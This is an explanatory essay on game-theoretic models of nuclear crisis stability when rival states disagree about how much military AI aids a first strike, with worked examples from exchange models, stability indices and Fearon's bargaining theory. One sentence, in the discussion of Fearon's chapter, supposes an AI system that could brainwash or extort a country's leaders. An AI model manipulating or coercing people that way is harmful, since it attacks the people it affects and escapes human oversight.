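# Game-theoretic models of crisis stability when states disagree about military AI advantage

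## Crisis stability and what AI could change

In nuclear strategy, a confrontation between two states has crisis stability when neither side gains by attacking first. Thomas Schelling, Albert Wohlstetter and other American strategists developed the idea in the late 1950s. They saw that an arsenal vulnerable to surprise attack could make its owner less safe, because it gave both sides a reason to fire early. Some analysts now expect AI to let an attacker find and destroy weapons that used to be safe. Others do not, and governments may be just as divided. Game theorists can model what happens when two rival states hold different beliefs about how much AI helps the state that strikes first or develops the technology first.

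Most of the vocabulary dates from the Cold War. A first strike is a nuclear attack on a rival that has not yet used its own nuclear weapons, and a second strike is the rival's reply. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. A disarming strike destroys or disables enough of the rival's nuclear forces to prevent unacceptable retaliation. While both sides can retaliate, the prospect of devastation deters each from a large attack. Most writers, including Pimpale (2026) in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, call this condition mutual assured destruction. First-strike advantage is the difference between a side's expected result if it attacks first and if its rival does.

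Arms race stability is a peacetime condition in which neither side gains by building up its forces. It can fail while crisis stability improves. For example, a government that responds to a rival's new sensors by buying more submarines has joined an arms race, but it has also made the next crisis safer if the submarines are hard to find. Authors define the looser term "strategic stability" differently. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) gives a narrow definition, the absence of any incentive to attempt a disarming nuclear first strike, and a broad one, the absence of military conflict between nuclear-armed states. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, uses a definition close to the narrow one.

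A pre-emptive attack comes from a state that believes its rival is about to attack. A preventive attack comes from a state that expects its rival to be stronger later and would rather fight now. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives a hypothetical example in which the United States fielded intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. An American strike to catch the Soviets before they diversified their forces would have been preventive. A Soviet strike to get in ahead of the American one would have been pre-emptive, so one state's preventive motive can give its rival a pre-emptive one. Authors often swap the two terms. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), for example, write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a bid to dominate all opposition risks a "preemptive strike", though an attack to stop a rival's rise is preventive by these definitions.

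### Games and equilibria

A game is a list of players, the actions open to each, what each player knows, and the payoff each receives from every combination of actions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player would gain by changing alone. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out a simple game in order to dispute it. The game represents the view that nations should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Two restrained states get 3 each, two racing states get 2 each, and a lone racer gets 4 while the other state gets 0. Racing gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does (4 against 3, or 2 against 0), so both states race and end up worse off than if neither had, which is a failure of arms race stability.

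A crisis has a different structure. In the invented example below, peace is worth 0 and every war is a loss, but a state loses less by attacking first than by being attacked first. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −100, −30 |
| A attacks | −30, −100 | −70, −70 |

First-strike advantage here is 70, the gap between −30 and −100. Even so, if B waits, A prefers to wait too, so peace is an equilibrium. Mutual attack is another, because a state sure of being hit prefers −70 to −100. A's choice depends on the probability *p* it assigns to an attack by B. Waiting yields −100*p*, and attacking yields −30(1 − *p*) − 70*p*. Waiting is better when *p* is below one half.

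Suppose A comes to believe that AI has improved its own strike, so that it would lose only 5 by attacking first, instead of 30. By the same calculation, the threshold falls to one in seven. A still prefers peace to attacking, but a much smaller suspicion is now enough to make it attack.

In a Bayesian game, each player has a "type", something it knows about itself and others know only as a probability. John Harsanyi introduced the formalism in 1967, and *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) builds on it with a model in which an AI system knows a hidden state of the world that affects the payoffs of an attacker and a defender. In the table's game, with A's original payoffs, suppose B may secretly own a tracking system that would make attacking first worth +10 to it. If B has the system, it attacks whatever A does. If A thinks there is a 25 percent chance that B has the system,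 there is an equilibrium in which A waits, and B also waits if it lacks the system. If A puts the chance at 60 percent, A attacks in every equilibrium, and B, knowing this, attacks even without the system. By A's own estimate, there is then a 40 percent chance that the two states fight although B lacks the system and wanted peace.

### Private information and differing priors

Asymmetric beliefs are different estimates of the same military fact. They have two sources, and the remedy depends on which one is at work.

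In the example just given, the disagreement comes from private information. One side knows something the other does not, although both accept the same prior probabilities. An ordinary B would benefit from opening its systems to inspection, and if A believed what it saw, the war would not happen. But a state that shows how its tracking works may also show its rival how to hide. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, notes that incentives for secrecy make it especially hard to signal a military AI capability by displaying it.

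Differing priors are disagreements that remain even when both sides have the same information. For example, state A might start out 90 percent confident that a system could find nearly all of state B's launchers, while B is only 10 percent confident. Both then watch the same exercise, and its result is three times as likely if the system works as if it does not. By Bayes's rule, A's confidence rises to about 96 percent and B's to 25 percent, so the gap narrows only from 80 points to 71 even though both saw the same evidence. A long run of trials would normally close the gap, but states cannot rehearse or repeat a real disarming strike. Horowitz points out a similar scarcity of data in early warning, where developers would have to train algorithms on simulated data because there have been so few nuclear attacks.

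Most formal work deals only with private information. Harsanyi's framework usually gives all players a common prior, and Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with a common prior cannot hold different estimates once their estimates are common knowledge. A model with a common prior therefore cannot represent two governments that compare their evidence openly and still disagree.

There are reasons to think AI will produce such disagreements. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI cannot be counted as easily as planes or missiles, and that existing measures of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two states could therefore go to war with each expecting to win. Lonergan also points to differences in strategic culture, which shape how a military interprets a new technology. Horowitz describes a life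 cycle in which users overrate a technology during an initial "hype period" and may later underrate it. Two militaries at different points in that cycle could judge the same system very differently.

Specialists who draw on much the same public evidence already disagree. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect AI to threaten the balance between great powers. According to Lonergan's summary, Edward Geist thinks AI may help deception more than detection and become a "fog of war machine" that protects nuclear deterrence.

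### What the states disagree about

Three separate beliefs tend to run together in discussions of an "AI advantage".

States may disagree about whether a disarming strike would work today. Of the beliefs they may disagree on, this one matters most in a crisis because it determines the perceived advantage of striking first, and therefore the pressure to pre-empt. It is also the belief most affected by differences in states' prior assumptions, because they lack trials to test it.

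States may also disagree about how far the rival's AI has advanced. Somebody usually knows the answer, so private information is the larger problem, but outsiders may misread even what is public. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, a Go-playing program built by DeepMind, a private company in London. The writers consistently treated the achievement as an extension of American state power. A state can trust its deterrent completely this year and still consider a preventive attack because of how far it thinks the rival's laboratories will have advanced in three years.

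The last question is what the rival would do with a lead. Patell and Guest call the worst case "trampling", in which the leader undermines another country's survival. Disclosure has a particular limit here because a government cannot reveal what its successors will want.

Patell and Guest draw a related distinction among three claims that an adversary of the United States might doubt: that AI can yield a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep doing so), that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use one to trample others. They argue that these doubts compound. A government that gave each claim a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance of being trampled at one in eight, and might need only modest reassurance to hold back from war. A government certain of all three would be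 very hard to reassure.

### How AI might help an attacker

Writers on the subject return to five routes, and each would change a different quantity in a model.

- AI could find hidden launchers and submarines, which raises the share of the rival's forces that a first strike destroys. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, argues that AI combined with space sensors, drones and cyber tools can now track mobile targets that nobody could follow reliably until recently. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, name the main hurdle: an attacker must find and follow all of a country's mobile nuclear systems, and finding one proves little.
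- AI-assisted cyberattacks on command networks could stop surviving weapons from receiving an order to fire. Rendall and his co-authors add that the victim might enter a confrontation without knowing that an intruder was already inside its systems.
- Better missile defence could intercept what remains. It need not stop a full attack, only the weapons left over after a first strike.
- Faster operations shorten the time for decisions, which makes waiting riskier. *Out of the Loop Again* reports that some strategists would answer compressed warning times with an automated nuclear response, a cure that most scholars reject.
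- A general lead in AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage. This route works mainly through expectations about the future, and so bears on races and preventive attack more than on any single crisis.

Rendall and colleagues report a substantial objection from James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent system's efforts to neutralise a nuclear deterrent. Whether a disarming strike is feasible depends on how many weapons survive it. But Rendall and his co-authors note that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, might make states quick to launch. This is consistent with the crisis game above, in which A's choice depended only on what A believed.

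### Military AI and nuclear forces in 2026

The nuclear situation has worsened for reasons that have little to do with AI. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor, and that there are now three nuclear "peers", although arms control was designed for two superpowers. The United States is also pursuing Golden Dome, a large air and missile defence programme that President Trump announced in January 2025.

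Accounts differ on how fast AI is entering this setting. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI into both conventional systems and nuclear command and control. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that nuclear uses are clearly "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. It is still working on the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks, but its main AI efforts are in planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions.

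Much of the difference probably comes from what one counts as nuclear. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that American early-warning systems are semi-automated and still rely on human operators to interpret what they detect. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to identify possible threats. Agahi adds that in the 2026 war against Iran, the American military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets, which made targeting much faster. Isabelle Williams, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, likewise places AI in intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. These are general military tools, but an attacker would also need several of them to find launchers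 or penetrate a command network.

Diplomacy has focused instead on the decision to launch. China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, and Britain and France have made similar statements. Perry World House notes that governments have disavowed algorithms that launch on their own but have not formally committed to renouncing them. Even a binding commitment would not restrict AI-assisted tracking.

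None of this shows that any state can carry out a disarming strike with AI. Horowitz says the evidence needed to assess AI's effect on strategic stability empirically does not yet exist, because AI's integration into the nuclear domain is at too early a stage. He expects that the more confident states are in their second-strike capability, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation. If he is right, a state that merely believes its forces are exposed may automate more, which would give its rival a real reason for alarm.

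### How little formal work there is

Formal models that combine AI, a military first strike and asymmetric beliefs are very hard to find. The nearest work leaves out at least one of the three. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analyses a race in which pre-emption means deploying AGI before the rival does, without attacking anyone's forces, and in which a failure harms both sides alike. Patell and Guest do model private information and preventive conflict, but the private information concerns American intentions, and they treat the success of a strike separately. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume that states are well informed about the military advantage that superintelligence would bring. They do so to criticise the case for racing on its own terms, but the assumption removes the disagreement at issue here. *AI Arms and Influence*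 (2026) has language models play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis, which is a simulation and has no equilibrium to solve for.

Analysts adapt older strategic models to study AI. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that nuclear deterrence theory is the richest body of thought in strategic studies on problems such as technological disruption, and that strategists will keep using it for AI. Analysts take a model of missiles, bargaining or surprise attack and change one input, such as the chance that a launcher survives or each government's estimate of its own odds of success. The older theorems still hold if their assumptions do, but the AI input is an estimate, and two governments may estimate it differently.

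## Counting the weapons that survive a first strike

The oldest kind of crisis stability model is the exchange model, in which one side attacks, the analyst counts the weapons the other side has left, and that side retaliates with them. The main input is the chance that a launcher survives the attack. *Stability* (1958), a secret American government paper on safeguards against surprise attack, used a mathematical model of this kind for missile forces.

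Suppose state A attacks 100 launchers belonging to state B and destroys each with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that it destroys all of them is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. If the probability per launcher is 0.95, the chance of destroying them all is only about 0.006, and on average five launchers survive. For a 90 percent chance of leaving none, A would need a probability of about 0.999 per launcher.

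These figures assume that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. At the other extreme, all 100 launchers would survive or be destroyed together. If each launcher still has a 0.95 probability of being destroyed, B still expects five survivors, but it now has a 95 percent chance of keeping none and a 5 percent chance of keeping all 100.

Real forces fall in between, because their launchers share equipment. Suppose A destroys each launcher with probability 0.95 and also mounts a cyberattack that has a 30 percent chance of cutting all the survivors off from their orders. The chance of no retaliation is then just over 30 percent. An analyst who treated the cyber risk as independent for each launcher would use a failure probability of 0.965 per launcher and get less than 3 percent.

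Chrzanowski (1991), in *Impact of a Reduced Nuclear Weapons Stockpile on Strategic Stability*, suggested that up-to-date intelligence and quick retargeting could make a smaller arsenal more effective, but warned that if retaliation came to depend on a few such assets, "a first-strike instability of a new sort could arise". An AI system that combined sensor data and assigned targets for a whole arsenal would be such an asset. An attacker can also depend on a single system. If A tracks every launcher with the same software and B finds a way to fool it, A may miss dozens of launchers at once.

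### Kent and Thaler's index

To measure the temptation to strike first from a count of surviving weapons, an analyst has to compare striking first with being struck. The best-known method comes from *First-Strike Stability*, a 1989 RAND report by Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general, and David Thaler. The report defines first-strike stability as a condition in which neither superpower perceives the other as motivated to strike first.

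1. Let one side strike first, and count the warheads that each side lands on the other's "value targets", the things a government most wants to keep. Repeat with the other side going first.
2. Convert warheads into damage, with diminishing returns, because an attacker hits the most valuable targets first. In an illustrative curve by Chrzanowski, half the value lies in 1,500 of 6,000 targets.
3. Work out each side's cost of going first and its cost of going second. The cost includes the damage the side suffers and, with some weight, the damage it fails to inflict.
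4. Divide the cost of going first by the cost of going second. A ratio near 1 means that a side gains little by striking first, and a ratio near 0 means that it gains a great deal.
5. Multiply the two sides' ratios to get the index.

Canavan (1997), in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, gives explicit formulas for two identical forces. Each side has *M* missiles with *m* warheads apiece, and a first striker aims a fraction *f* of its warheads at the rival's missiles. One warhead destroys a missile with probability *p*. The number of warheads that land on value targets is then

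*F* = (1 − *f*)*mM* in the first strike, and

*S* = *mM*(1 − *p*)^(*fm*) in the retaliation.

Let *k* be 1 divided by the number of value targets, and let *L* be the weight a government gives to damage it fails to inflict. The costs of going first and second are

*C*₁ = (1 − e^(−*kS*) + *L*e^(−*kF*)) / (1 + *L*)

*C*₂ = (1 − e^(−*kF*) + *L*e^(−*kS*)) / (1 + *L*)

and each side's ratio is *C*₁/*C*₂. Take 1,000 missiles with three warheads each, 1,000 value targets, *p* = 0.6, *f* = 0.7 and *L* = 1. The first striker lands 900 warheads on value targets. Each enemy missile faces 2.1 warheads on average and survives with probability 0.15, so about 440 warheads come back. Going first costs 0.38 and going second 0.62, which gives a ratio of about 0.6. The forces are identical, so both sides have this ratio, and the product is a little under 0.4.

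Canavan finds that the ratio is about 0.25 when the kill probability *p* is high and rises to 1 when *p* drops to 0.4. The retaliation is then about as large as the first strike, so the attacker has used up most of its warheads and gained nothing. Putting fewer warheads on each missile also raises the ratio. Kent's memoir, published by RAND in 2008, gives the example of an American plan to put 50 ten-warhead MX missiles in vulnerable silos. An attacker that fired two warheads at a silo, each with a 70 percent chance of success, would have a 91 percent chance of destroying ten American warheads.

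The number of weapons alone is therefore a poor guide to stability. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) found no undue instability in the American and Soviet forces of the day, but warned that cuts in warheads could reduce stability unless both countries also based their weapons in ways that made them harder to destroy.

The first-strike advantage in this model is *C*₂ − *C*₁ = e^(−*kS*) − e^(−*kF*), which does not depend on the weight *L*. Canavan reports that the ratio hardly depends on *L* either, but he tested this with a kill probability of 0.6. With the same formulas and allocation of warheads, a kill probability of 0.9 gives a ratio of 0.27 if *L* is 1 and 0.04 if *L* is 0. Analysts who expect AI to make a disarming strike possible have very high kill probabilities in mind, and at those values the ratio depends heavily on how much a government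 cares about hurting its rival, which nobody can measure. Canavan calls the cost formula "plausible, but not unique".

### O'Neill's measure of mutual fear

Multiplying the ratios also hides which side has a reason to strike first. The index is 0.25 when both sides have a ratio of 0.5, and also when one side has a ratio of 0.25 and the other has a ratio of 1. In the first case, each government has a reason to strike and a reason to suspect the other. In the second, the government with a ratio of 1 has nothing to gain by going first, so its rival has much less cause to fear a surprise attack.

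In *A Measure for Crisis Instability with an Application to Space-Based Antimissile Systems*, O'Neill (1987) defines crisis instability as the danger of war that arises because each side fears the other is about to attack. He sets out criteria that any measure of this danger should meet, and derives an index from axioms based on game theory. Deriving the index from axioms is an advantage over Kent and Thaler's approach, in which the cost formula and the use of a product are reasonable choices among many. But O'Neill's index still uses the results of a modelled nuclear exchange, so an error in the kill probability affects both indexes.

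Both approaches find that missile defences usually reduce stability. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that stability would generally suffer if either superpower deployed a nationwide defence against the other's missiles. O'Neill found that defences tend to do harm unless they are very large and give the side that strikes first no special advantage in attacking the other's defences. A defence is most valuable to the side that strikes first, because it then has to stop only the missiles that survived the attack.

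### Two estimates of the same probability

Kent and Thaler's definition refers to what each superpower perceives, but analysts normally compute the index from a single set of numbers. An invented example shows what happens when the two governments use different numbers.

State A has a large arsenal and AI-assisted tracking. State B has 100 launchers with one warhead each and cannot disarm A. A cares only about damage to itself, which is 1 − e^(−*n*/10) when *n* warheads hit it. If B fires all 100 first, the damage to A is almost 1. If A strikes first, the damage to A depends on how many launchers it misses.

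| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives | A's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.003% | 0.63 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% | 0.39 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% | 0.10 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.01 |

Suppose A believes the figure is 0.99 and B believes it is 0.95. Suppose also that B would suffer the same devastation whoever struck first, so its ratio is 1 on either estimate. A then computes an index of 0.10 for the pair and B computes 0.39, although their estimates differ by only four percentage points.

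If A loses nothing under peace and its strike would land before B's, A loses less by attacking once the probability of an attack by B exceeds A's ratio. A estimates this threshold at about 10 percent, while B thinks it is about 39 percent. If B puts its launchers on alert as a precaution and A's estimate of the risk of attack rises from 5 to 20 percent, A will attack, even though B believes the risk is still well below A's threshold.

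The opposite error, in which A believes 0.95 and B fears 0.99, is dangerous in a different way because B will think that A needs very little provocation to attack. B may scatter its launchers or let local commanders fire without orders, and A may take either step as preparation for war. B also has a motive to fire first that its ratio of 1 doesn't reflect, since if it cares at all about punishing A, it would rather fire 100 warheads than the one it expects to survive.

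### Can AI defeat a second-strike force?

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the best-known case for high kill probabilities in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017). Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons. States have mostly protected those weapons by putting them in hardened sites, such as concrete silos, or by hiding them. Lieber and Press argue that the computer revolution has weakened both methods, because accurate guidance makes silos easier to destroy, and better sensors and data processing make hidden weapons easier to find.

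Machine learning could help with the search, but a disarming strike needs the results in real time, as *A Stable Nuclear Future?* points out. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour can be 20 kilometres away by the end of a half-hour missile flight. If Bracken is right that AI can now follow mobile targets, that removes part of this difficulty.

The political scientist James Fearon argues the opposite in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He accepts that AI could improve a first strike's odds of success against a force that stays as it is, but doubts that an attacker could ever be confident of disarming a state that has arranged its forces to survive one.

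Fearon's main reason is that nobody can test the plan. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same time, through thousands of uncertain steps that it could never rehearse together. He doesn't see how AI would reliably estimate the probability that such an attack would succeed. In the table's terms, a government may calculate 0.99 but be unable to rule out 0.95.

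The defender can also deliberately make the problem harder. Suppose B adds 300 decoys to its 100 launchers, A cannot tell them apart, and A has 200 perfectly reliable warheads. A should expect to destroy half the real launchers. Fearon draws on Edward Geist, who argues that an attacker may be unable to combine data from many sensors into one accurate picture, however good its computers are. Fearon relies on the weaker claim that decoys and deception can make the task steadily more difficult.

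Randomisation sets another limit, because no system can use past behaviour to predict a route that a commander picks by tossing a coin in private. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, generalises the point using mixed strategies, in which a player chooses among its options at random. Even a perfect intelligence will lose a good part of the time against an opponent who does this well. B also needs concealment, because a sensor watching a road can still see a launcher that took it at random.

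B could also rely on weapons that A isn't counting. Fearon suggests that a frightened state could hide nuclear devices in its rival's territory, in the oceans or in distant orbits. He cites Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered autonomous torpedo, as an existing response to American missile defence. He also relays Andrew Lim's suggestion that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

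Fearon expects rigorous air-gapping (physical separation from outside networks) and printed code tables to protect launch orders from cyberattack. He adds that a disabled command network would probably recover, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. In the earlier example, then, a 30 percent chance of keeping B's surviving weapons from firing does little for A if B can fire them the next day.

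Fearon's argument is strongest for large, varied arsenals whose owners have time to adapt. Decoys and new submarines take years to build, and he concedes that how fast a state responds would depend on politics and organisation. A state with a few dozen launchers and a poor economy may not adapt in time. He admits that he has no answer to an AI system that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, although he regards such powers as fanciful.

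Rendall and colleagues reply that even unjustified fear might make states quick to launch, and other contributors to the volume containing Fearon's chapter support this view. Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent, and Karl Mueller also treats leaders' beliefs as central. Weisiger agrees with Fearon on the facts and concludes that military AI will destabilise politics only if leaders accept inflated claims about it, which is a large exception. The argument from testing can support either side, since a country that cannot rehearse a disarming strike cannot show its rival that the strike would fail.

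Fearon largely agrees about the main danger. He thinks a leader is unlikely to calmly plan a first strike just because the odds have improved, and he sees more risk in an intense crisis, when each side may fear that the other will strike first. So even if he is right about the true probability, an exchange model of a crisis has to include the two governments' own estimates of it.

### What the index leaves out

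Even with better estimates, the index would not explain why states go to war. A low ratio means that a state would rather strike than be struck, but in most crises it can also wait and may never be attacked. The index assigns no payoff to peace. If *L* is greater than 0, the cost formula counts the damage that a state at peace has not inflicted as a cost to that state, which makes little sense as a description of why governments fight. Canavan's *Games with Estimation of Non-Damage Objectives* makes the related criticism that analyses based on first-strike stability omit the objective that gives rise to conflict. Davis's *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (1989) models how people decide whether to strike, as well as the forces they command.

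The index also omits what A thinks B believes. In the table's example, B thought its alert was safe because it was wrong about A's threshold. If B had known A's estimate, it might have kept its launchers at home even while thinking the estimate foolish. In *Crisis Stability*, Seidman (1990) models this interaction directly and asks whether each side's initial suspicions are enough to make one or both strike rather than wait. In his model, the effect of a population defence depends on whether it is thin or thick, because changing one side's protection also changes what its rival expects it to do.

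Finally, neither side in an exchange model can make an offer, such as A promising not to target B's submarines or B giving up whatever the crisis is about. War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some settlement that each would prefer to fighting. In earlier work, from 1995, Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one.

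## Bargaining when each side thinks AI favours it

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two states, A and B, that have to divide something worth 1, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. A wins with probability *p*, and B wins otherwise. The fighting itself does harm worth *a* to A and *b* to B, both measured against the value of the prize. A therefore expects *p* − *a* from a war, and B expects 1 − *p* − *b*.

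A prefers peace if its share is larger than *p* − *a*, and B prefers peace if A's share is smaller than *p* + *b*. The settlements between those limits form the bargaining range, whose width equals the total cost of the war, *a* + *b*. In Fearon's illustration, two players can agree on a split of $100, or each can pay $20 for an even chance of winning the whole sum. The gamble is worth $30 to each player, so both would rather have any split that gives each of them at least $31.

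A stronger state gets better terms, but it also saves money by not fighting, so strength alone doesn't explain war. This result needs three assumptions. The states must accept that there is a true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. Each must prefer half the prize to a coin toss for the whole. They must also be able to divide the prize, which looks difficult if the dispute is about who will build a decisive AI system first. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes often explain wars, because states can add money or other issues to a deal. By that reasoning, rivals could trade computing power or a share of the profits from AI, and the hard part would be making each side keep its word.

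### Adding a first-strike advantage

Now suppose the odds depend on who attacks first. Let *p* be A's chance of winning if A attacks first, and *q* its chance if B does. A won't attack if its share is at least *p* − *a*. B won't attack if A's share is at most *q* + *b*. Both conditions can hold only if

*p* − *q* ≤ *a* + *b*.

The left side is the first-strike advantage, measured in probability of victory. If it exceeds the total cost of war, at least one state gains by attacking, whatever division the states agree on.

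Suppose *p* = 0.75, *q* = 0.45, each side's costs are 0.1, and A wins with probability 0.6 if both attack at once. Under a 60–40 split, A could get 0.65 instead of 0.6 by attacking first, and B could get 0.45 instead of 0.4. If both attack, A gets 0.5 and B gets 0.3, which is worse for both than the split. Yet each state does better by attacking whatever the other does, just as each does better by racing in the racing game described earlier. Fearon compares the two states to gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but have no sheriff to stop either from shooting the other in the back. Repeating the game doesn't solve this commitment problem, because the loser may not survive to punish the winner.

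Fearon calls this pre-emptive war, although each state here would attack even if it were sure that the other would not. He thinks the extreme case is rare. He finds no European leader in July 1914 who reasoned that war was inevitable whatever the diplomats agreed, even though these leaders apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first. They had been at peace with the same weapons the month before. He thinks it more likely that a first-strike advantage narrows the bargaining range and makes other problems harder to solve. A sudden improvement in AI would weaken the comparison with 1914, because the states would have no record of living peacefully with the new capability.

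An "offensive advantage" creates the gunslingers' problem only if it improves the odds of whoever attacks first. If AI reduces the lives and money an attacker loses without improving its odds, the bargaining range narrows but doesn't close as long as attacking still involves some loss. If AI makes total victory and total defeat both more likely, the range can widen, because states that care mainly about survival will fear war more.

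### When the two governments disagree

Fearon notes that conflicting estimates can also close the range. Two players who were each certain of winning the $100 would both hold out for $80. But in his first-strike case the states agree about the odds. Letting them disagree extends his model, so that *p* is A's own estimate of its chances if it attacks first and *q* is B's estimate of A's chances if B attacks first. The condition for peace is unchanged, since each government decides whether to attack using its own estimate. With costs of 0.1 each, the results are as follows.

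| Belief about AI | *p* | *q* | Least A will accept | Most B will concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It changes nothing | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| A alone thinks it adds 0.20 to A's chances | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| B comes to agree with A | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Each thinks it adds 0.10 to its own chances | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Each thinks it adds 0.10 to the other's chances | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

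When only A believes its AI gives it an advantage, no deal is possible. Once B shares that belief, a deal is possible again, and A gets about 0.20 more than before. When each side is a little too confident, their errors add up and leave no acceptable split, although either error alone would have left exactly one. Pessimism makes a deal easier to find.

A deal can be impossible even when two governments agree about the advantage, because *p* and *q* describe different events. Both governments could accept that A wins with probability 0.75 if A attacks first and 0.45 if B does. These are the numbers in the second row, where there is no deal. So the pattern these rows suggest, that an agreed advantage changes the terms while a disputed one can remove the deal, is only partly right.

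To separate the two causes, let *r* be A's own estimate of its chances if B attacks first. Then

*p* − *q* = (*p* − *r*) + (*r* − *q*).

The first bracket is the first-strike advantage as A sees it, and the second is the disagreement between the governments about what happens if B attacks. If A thinks its AI would help it equally in attack and defence, *r* is 0.65, and the gap of 0.30 consists of 0.10 of first-strike advantage and 0.20 of disagreement. B can then restore the deal by accepting A's estimates. If A thinks its AI would help only when it attacks first, *r* is 0.45, and the whole gap is first-strike advantage. Even if B accepted all of A's estimates in this case, it would have no offer that A would honour.

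Whether agreeing on which side AI favours makes war less likely depends on what the AI does. Better planning and intelligence analysis probably help a state whether or not it attacks first. A system for finding a rival's launchers is most useful to a state that strikes before those launchers fire, and convincing the rival that it works wouldn't make its owner any less tempted to strike first.

### If the enemy can retaliate with nuclear weapons

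Costs of 0.1 describe a limited war. If the two sides' costs add up to more than 1, no pair of estimates can eliminate the bargaining range, because *p* − *q* can never exceed 1. A nuclear power that expects retaliation will usually face costs that high. Between nuclear powers, a dispute about AI therefore matters most if it is about whether there would be any retaliation.

A further extension shows how sensitive the result then becomes. Suppose retaliation by B would cost A five times the value of the prize. A's strike disarms B with probability *d*, and A takes everything. Otherwise A gains nothing and suffers the retaliation. Either way A pays 0.1 for the attack, so it expects

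*d* − 0.1 − 5(1 − *d*) = 6*d* − 5.1.

A's minimum demand is 0.30 at *d* = 0.90, 0.60 at 0.95, and 0.84 at 0.99. Each percentage point of confidence raises it by six points, compared with one point in the limited war.

If B cannot disarm A, it would rather give up the whole prize than start a war, so there is always a settlement that both prefer to war, but B may not offer it. If A believes *d* is 0.99 and B believes it is 0.95, B will think that a share of 0.65 is more than enough to keep A from attacking, while A will accept no less than 0.84. Fearon's later doubts about whether anyone could estimate such a probability apply here too. A cautious government would want a wide margin before relying on 0.99, but B cannot be sure how cautious A is.

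### A generous offer or a risky one

B knows that it may be wrong about A, but it may still choose to risk war. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, use a standard model to show when that makes sense. B makes one offer, and A either accepts it or fights. A may be strong or weak, and only A knows which. B can offer enough to satisfy a strong A, which is more than a weak A needs, or it can offer just enough to satisfy a weak A and risk war with a strong one.

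Let *D* be the difference between a strong A's chance of winning and a weak A's. B should make the generous offer only if it thinks the probability that A is strong is greater than

*D* / (*D* + *a* + *b*).

Suppose A wins a war with probability 0.75 if its AI works and 0.55 if it doesn't, whoever attacks first, and war costs each side 0.1. B can make the generous offer of 0.65, which A accepts either way, or the risky offer of 0.45, which A rejects if its AI works. The risky offer is better for B if it thinks the chance that the AI works is below one half. If B puts that chance at 40 percent, the generous offer leaves it with 0.35 and the risky offer gives it 0.39 on average, so it makes the risky offer and accepts what it believes is a 40 percent chance of war.

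If a working AI instead raises A's chance of winning to 0.95, the threshold rises to two thirds. The more a working AI would help A, the more certain B has to be that it works before making the generous offer, because that offer concedes more. Higher costs of war lower the threshold. If *D* is 0.2 and the two sides' costs add up to 2, B will risk a less generous offer only if it is more than 90 percent sure that the AI doesn't work.

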